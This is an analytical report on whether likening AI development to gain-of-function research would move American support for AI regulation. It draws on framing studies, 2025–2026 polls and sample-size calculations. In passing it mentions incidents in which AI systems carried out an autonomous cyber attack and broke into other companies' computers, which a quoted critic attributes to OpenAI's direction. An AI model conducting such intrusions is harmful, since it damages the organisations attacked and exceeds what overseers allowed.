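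James Druckman and Toby Bolsen's 2011 experiments used carbon nanotubes and genetically modified foods to study how people form opinions about unfamiliar technologies. Adding facts to a one-sided argument did little to make it more persuasive. Once people had formed an opinion, they tended to interpret neutral facts as supporting it.

This suggests that an early comparison could stick even without detailed evidence for it. By 2026, though, it may have been too late for an early comparison to shape opinions of AI. Nearly 8 in 10 Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Someone who already uses a chatbot at work, or fears losing their job to one, has more to base an opinion on than a comparison with virology.

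### Tests of messages about AI

The closest thing to a test of wording alone is an experiment that Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran in the United States between January and May 2026, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* It tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think" and "make decisions", affects what people believe about it. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles explaining either large language models or recommendation systems, and then answered questions on the same topics again. Some read a version of the articles that described AI in human terms, and others read a version that did not.

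Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants. They compared changes in opinion on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 measures favored the conclusion that the wording made no meaningful difference, and the other was inconclusive.

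A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They did become less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. But the articles had no clear effect on whether participants thought humans might lose control of AI.

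This fits the idea that content matters more than vocabulary. But most readers would hardly notice the change in human terms, whereas "AI is gain-of-function research" is meant to be noticed. The comparison with nuclear weapons was a small part of several pages of warnings, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The study also didn't measure whether participants wanted more regulation. Someone could become gloomier about AI and still doubt that the government would improve matters.

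For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI risks in October 2025 and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered six themes, and the theme made more difference than the style of the message. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in between and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

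The researchers work for organizations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have a reason to look for effective messages, but no obvious reason to favor messages about jobs over messages about extinction. A bigger limitation is that the method only ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure whether any of them changed people's minds. Still, an argument that AI could escape like a virus seems closer to the themes that did poorly than to the ones that did well, unless the speaker can make it concrete.

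Concreteness made the difference in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in August, in which participants turned a dial while listening to a message to show how they felt from moment to moment. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

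For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. The firm said this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer treated future dangers as far-fetched. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The firm published no scores or sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding is still plausible, and it supports the idea that a causal story can work on people who don't already know it. It also suggests that a speaker who can tell the Hugging Face story may not need to compare AI to virology, because that story has the same plot as the laboratory-leak story, it happened, and it is about AI.

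Longer explanations can also change opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public talk and discussion at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who had known the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. The result may not apply to typical voters, who would hear a slogan instead of a lecture, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and was already very worried.

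Comparing answers to different versions of a poll question doesn't isolate the effect of framing if the versions also describe different policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey of likely voters, found that support for AI oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the question described it. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is a specific policy rather than another term for "oversight", so some of the 19-point range must come from differences in what people were agreeing to. None of the versions mentioned in the results referred to viruses or laboratories.

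### People who might react against it

Democrats favored funding gain-of-function research by a wide margin in 2021, and scientists continue to defend it in public. In an August 2026 article in the Baltimore Sun, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued that the United States needs the research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson attacks their article in *Headwinds and harm* and accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind.

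If such people are told that AI is like gain-of-function research, they might conclude that AI is useful work that carries risks and needs competent supervision, which is what many virologists say about their own field. The comparison is more likely to damage the speaker's credibility than to make them oppose regulation. A microbiologist who hears the term misused may wonder what else the speaker has got wrong.

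After the July incident, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a similar objection to two other alarming terms, "rogue" and "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quoted her view that these terms obscure the fact that OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them the access they needed. A label probably isn't helping if people who would naturally support regulation spend their time correcting it in public.

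People who distrust the critics of gain-of-function research could react more strongly. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson reported in 2012 that Americans moved away from a policy when they learned that a leader of the other party supported it, while an endorsement from their own party's leader did not persuade them. Naming the parties instead of individual politicians did not have this effect. By this logic, the term "gain-of-function" may repel liberals less than the people usually associated with it do. Borelli's article mocks Fauci for staying silent before the Senate and praises Trump, and a liberal reader would probably object to both before reaching the argument about AI.

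The word "backfire" can exaggerate the danger, however. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found almost no cases where a correction made people hold a false belief more firmly. A comparison isn't a correction, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that people who dislike a message usually ignore or discount it, and that only a few adopt the opposite view out of spite. Opponents of the gain-of-function label would most likely think a little less of the speaker and keep the same view of AI.

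### How a researcher could test the comparison

A researcher could test this directly with a simple experiment, assigning people at random to four groups and giving all of them the same facts about AI, including the July incident. The first group would read only those facts. The second would also read that AI development is a kind of gain-of-function research. The third would instead read a short account of how a virus might escape from a laboratory that was making it more dangerous, without the phrase "gain-of-function", and the fourth would read both additions. The researcher could add neutral detail about AI to the shorter texts to make all four equally long. Everyone would then say whether they supported a specific measure, such as mandatory incident reporting, with "not sure" as an option.

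The difference between the first two groups would show what the phrase achieves by itself. The difference between the last two would show whether it adds anything once people have heard the story. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, when support is near 50 percent, each group would need about 1,570 people:

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

That makes nearly 6,300 people, a large sample for a poll but feasible online. If a third of them were Democrats, the margin of error for the phrase's effect among Democrats would be about 6 points, so the poll could detect a strong reaction against the phrase but not a mild one.

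The three possible explanations also predict different patterns. If the phrase reminds people of a judgement they already hold, it should affect mainly those who know about the research and condemn it. If it works as a political signal, the opinions of Republicans and Democrats should diverge, even among people who can't say what the research is. If the story itself changes opinions, the third group should differ from the first among people of all parties, whether or not they know the phrase. The researcher would have to ask about familiarity in a separate survey some weeks earlier, because asking just before the experiment would draw attention to the phrase.

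Varying the speaker would also help. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested public figures' statements about AI on American voters with the speakers' names removed, so that people would judge the words alone. A test of the gain-of-function comparison could show some participants an anonymous version and others the same text under the name of a well-known Republican or Democrat. The researcher should then contact everyone again a month later, since the effect of a single message often fades within weeks.

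## How far the comparison could move support for AI regulation

If the gain-of-function comparison persuaded everyone who knows the phrase, dislikes the research and doesn't yet want more AI regulation, support for regulation would rise by about 4 percentage points. The actual effect is probably below 1 point, since few people change their minds after hearing a new comparison. The comparison could do more to make people want stricter rules or care more about the issue, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would.

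### Where the public stands

In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but nonpartisan pollsters also find large majorities, which vary in size with the question.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But people who were happy with the existing rules could also choose to "maintain" them, so the 80 percent may not all have wanted new ones.

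A question about the government's record comes closer to measuring demand for new rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that in early 2026, 65 percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reported that another 26 percent thought the level of regulation was about right and 8 percent thought the government had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 percent wanted the government to do more.

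YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), from March, found that 79 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of the AI industry, including 59 percent who wanted much more. YouGov's *AI* (2026), begun eleven days later, found that 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI itself, but only 48 percent wanted much more. That 11-point difference is larger than the 5 points or so that chance could explain. The first poll asked about AI alongside other industries, and thinking about companies might have made respondents stricter.

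*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults held this view after the summer's AI security incidents. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 people on 24–28 September. The table compares the parties' answers across these polls, and a dash means the published article gave no figure.

| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
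| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | More regulation of the AI industry | 79% | 86% | 76% | 77% |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |

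Majorities in both parties take the cautious side on every question, though the gap between the parties ranges from 9 to 24 points. It is widest on whether the government has done too little, perhaps because some Republicans don't want to criticize a government their own party runs.

The incidents seem to have changed these opinions only modestly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February 2026, almost the same as the AP-NORC figure from September. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a position. Among those who took a position, the share saying "too quickly" was 75 percent in February and 65 percent in September. This drop doesn't show that concern fell, because people who are unsure may choose "about right" when a poll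 doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer.

Polls that ask the same question over time are a better guide to how far support could move. Navigator recorded a 6-point rise in support for more AI regulation between December 2025 and October 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

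### Particular measures and priorities

AI regulation keeps majority support when pollsters mention specific rules. In September 2026, 86 percent of adults favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented respondents with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. They found it fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favored all five domestic proposals.

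People are less certain about how the federal and state governments should divide the work of regulating AI. In YouGov's April survey, 11 percent were unsure whether they wanted more or less regulation, but 30 percent were unsure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Another 31 percent supported blocking them. When the AI Policy Institute offered other arrangements, such as letting states act until Congress does, only 16 percent wanted to bar state rules. Many voters evidently want regulation but have no settled view of how it should work.

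They also doubt that the government can regulate AI well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 67 percent of respondents to Pew's February survey lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate it, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. An advocate who uses the gain-of-function comparison might weaken people's trust in the oversight they would otherwise prefer, because many know the research from accusations that experts misjudged a danger and officials hid it.

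Wanting regulation is also different from caring much about it. In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Calling one issue urgent costs a respondent nothing, because it doesn't mean putting any other issue lower. When Navigator had people choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, far fewer picked AI:

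| Month | AI among top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

The share tripled in ten months, but in October 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 41 percent chose healthcare. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters favor AI regulation but few will base their vote on it.

### Why high support limits persuasion

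The ceiling effect is the limit on persuasion when most people already agree. If 75 percent of the public wants more regulation, a message could add at most 25 percentage points, and one that persuaded a tenth of the remaining people would add 2.5. The same message could add 5 points if only half of the public already wanted more regulation.

People who don't already want more AI regulation are probably harder to persuade than those who do. In YouGov's April survey, 9 percent wanted no change, 4 percent wanted less regulation and 11 percent were not sure (the total falls a point short because of rounding). Those who want less regulation have usually heard the argument that AI is dangerous and rejected it. The unsure are a more promising audience, but some of them pay little attention to politics and may never hear the comparison.

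When support for regulation is already high, persuasion can also go unnoticed. Someone who moves from wanting somewhat more regulation to wanting much more counts as a supporter both times, so a poll that reports only total support will show no change.

### The largest plausible shift

Three figures give a rough upper limit on how much the reputation of gain-of-function research could add. Let *k* be the share of people who know the phrase, *o* the share who oppose the research and *r* the share who don't yet favor more AI regulation. If the three are independent of each other, and every reachable person changes sides, then

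gain = *k* × *o* × *r*

In the earlier polls, *k* was 38 percent and *o* was 31 percent, so about 12 percent of people would both know the phrase and oppose the research. With YouGov's April figure of 25 percent for *r*, the gain is 0.38 × 0.31 × 0.25, or about 3 points.

In Navigator's October survey, the most recent on the general question, *r* is 34 percent, which raises the gain to 4 points. The gain is larger because a different pollster asked a different question, not because the public turned against regulation after April. Navigator's own series rose over the year.

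Knowledge and opposition may not be independent, though, because people who dislike the research might be much more likely to have heard of it. There are fewer opponents than people who know the phrase, so every opponent could know it. The formula would then be *o* × *r*. The table shows the results for several values of *r*, including one from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), where 59 percent wanted strict regulation and 25 percent minimal.

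| Measure | Not yet in favor | Gain if independent | Gain if all opponents know the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety standards (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 14% | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |
| More regulation (YouGov, April) | 25% | 2.9 points | 7.8 points |
| More regulation (Navigator Research, October) | 34% | 4.0 points | 10.5 points |
| Strict regulation (Rutgers University, August) | 41% | 4.8 points | 12.7 points |

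These estimates rest on several assumptions:

- Everyone who claims to know the phrase really does, although some people overclaim.
- Opposition to the research is the same in 2026 as in June 2021, when pollsters measured it.
- Opposing government funding for the research is the same as condemning the research itself.
- Likely voters, who supplied *k* and *o*, are similar to the wider public.
- Opponents of the research are as likely as anyone else to favor AI regulation already.
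- All of them accept that AI development is a kind of gain-of-function research and change their answer because of it.
- Nobody who favors AI regulation turns against it.

The assumption about who already favors AI regulation can be wrong in either direction. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to know the phrase "gain of function" and to oppose the research, and less likely to want AI regulation, so more of the people the comparison could persuade are Republicans. Applying the formula separately to each party's figures and weighting the results by the party shares in Rasmussen's May sample gives a gain of about 5 points, or 12 if nearly all opponents know the phrase. But people who think virologists are reckless may well think the same of AI developers, and so may already favor regulating them. No pollster has published answers about both gain-of-function research and AI regulation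 from the same people.

The least realistic assumption is that the comparison would persuade everyone. If it worked as well as the average metaphor in past experiments, it would shift opinion by about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to raise support for regulation from 66 percent to about 71 percent in a group. A 5-point gain among the 12 percent who know the phrase and oppose the research would add 0.6 points nationally. If all opponents of the research know the phrase, the national gain would be about 1.5 points.

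Losses among people who already favor AI regulation could cancel even that gain. Under the same assumptions, about 17 percent of the public knows the phrase, doesn't oppose the research and already favors AI regulation (0.38 × 0.69 × 0.66), more than four times the 4 percent whom the comparison could win over. If the comparison persuaded a fifth of the smaller group but put off a twentieth of the larger one, support would stay about the same. There's no evidence that it would put off that many.

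### What a definition changes

Explaining the phrase removes the familiarity limit, raising *k* in the formula to 100 percent. The largest possible gain is again about 10 points if the share opposing the research stays at 31 percent. It could be larger if the explanation also makes people more hostile to the research, as the material in the 2017 dual-use survey seems to have done.

However, those points would come from the explanation, not from the phrase's reputation. Listeners new to the phrase would presumably object just as much if the speaker left it out and said that AI companies were making systems more dangerous in order to study them.

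The name "gain-of-function" could still help the explanation. Listeners learn from it that the practice is real and has already caused a public controversy, and they get a phrase to look up or repeat. The name could also do harm by making a simple idea sound technical or bringing Fauci into a conversation about AI.

An advocate could also choose a comparison that people already understand. When reporters asked Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about AI, he brought up the film *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most people would call the film far-fetched, but an advocate wouldn't have to explain it to them.

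### Could it make people want stricter rules?

A defender of the comparison could reply that general support is the wrong thing to measure. Most of the public already supports AI regulation, but the campaign for it lacks voters who care enough to punish politicians for inaction, and perhaps enough support for stricter measures.

The ceiling effect is much weaker on these questions. In April, 52 percent of YouGov's respondents did not say they wanted much more regulation, and in October, 79 percent of Navigator's did not put AI among their top five issues. Under the same assumptions as before, persuading every reachable person would add 6 points to the share who say they want much more regulation and 9 points to the share who put AI in their top five.

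People's priorities have also changed quickly. Between August and October, the share who put AI among their top issues nearly doubled, so people can evidently start to care more about AI even when their basic position is stable. But real incidents probably caused most of the increase. In those months, there was news of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers and of AI executives asking for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of adults said they had followed the news about the slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*.

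Support for the strictest measures depends heavily on which alternatives a pollster offers. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, after the summer's incidents, Quinnipiac gave people four options for powerful AI systems. Thirty percent chose to stop development until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47 percent chose to slow it down. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the AI Policy Institute offered standards as an alternative.

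The gain-of-function comparison could raise support for stopping AI development, since people who know the phrase associate it with demands to end that research. But it doesn't address the belief that the United States needs to develop AI faster than China, which a campaigner who wants a pause has to overcome. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans hold this belief and that very few want to stop AI development completely.

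The reply is right that there is more room for an effect on these questions, but that doesn't show the comparison would have one. If it shifted opinion only as much as an average metaphor does, and only among the 12 percent who know the phrase and oppose the research, support on either question would still rise by less than 1 point.

### An experiment that could settle it

The four-group test outlined earlier could separate the phrase from the laboratory story, but it was large enough to detect only a 5-point effect. A decisive experiment would need to detect smaller effects and show whether gain-of-function research works any better than another comparison. Researchers could assign people at random to five messages of equal length, all with the same facts about AI and the same request for regulation:

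| Group | What the message adds |
|---|---|
| Plain appeal | Nothing |
| Label alone | AI development is a kind of gain-of-function research |
| Label with definition | The same claim, with a sentence explaining the research |
| Description without label | The same explanation and comparison, without the phrase |
| Different analogy | AI development is like building an early nuclear reactor |

Comparing the first four groups would again separate the effect of the phrase from that of the explanation. If the nuclear analogy raises support as much as the gain-of-function comparison does, advocates have no particular reason to bring up virology.

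Afterwards, everyone would answer Navigator's questions on regulation and on the top five issues, and Quinnipiac's question on the pace of development. These existing questions would let researchers compare the plain-appeal group with national polls. As in the four-group test, researchers would ask participants some weeks earlier whether they were familiar with the phrase, and this time also whether they opposed the research.

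Suppose that the label raises support from 75 to 78 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, each group would need about 3,100 people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,130

Five groups would need nearly 16,000 people in total. If support starts at Navigator's 66 percent, each group would need about 3,800 people, because answers vary more when the public is more evenly divided.

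Showing that the label works better on people who know it takes many more participants. Suppose half of the participants know the phrase, and the researchers want to detect a 3-point difference between the label's effect on them and its effect on everyone else. They would estimate each effect from half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of the standard error). Subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. The experiment would therefore need four times as many people, or about 12,500 per group. If only 38 percent knew the phrase, it would need about 13,300 per group.

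Even these samples would be too small to detect the 0.6-point effect estimated above, which would take nearly 100,000 people per group across the whole public. A cheaper approach is to use the earlier survey to find people who know the phrase and oppose the research, then assign only them to the plain appeal or the label alone. If the label raises their support from 66 to 71 percent, about 1,350 people per group would be enough. If they make up 12 percent of the public, researchers would need to screen about 23,000 people to find 2,700 of them. The researchers could then multiply the effect by this group's share of the public to estimate the national gain.

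The same screening would find about 6,000 people who know the phrase but don't oppose the research. Researchers could assign them to the same two messages to check whether the comparison loses existing supporters, and could detect a fall in support of about 3.5 points or more.

A follow-up four to six weeks later would require more participants. If a fifth of the participants drop out by then, each group in the targeted experiment would have to start with about 1,700 people instead of 1,350. If the effect had also faded from 5 points to 2.5, each group would have to start with nearly 7,000, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.
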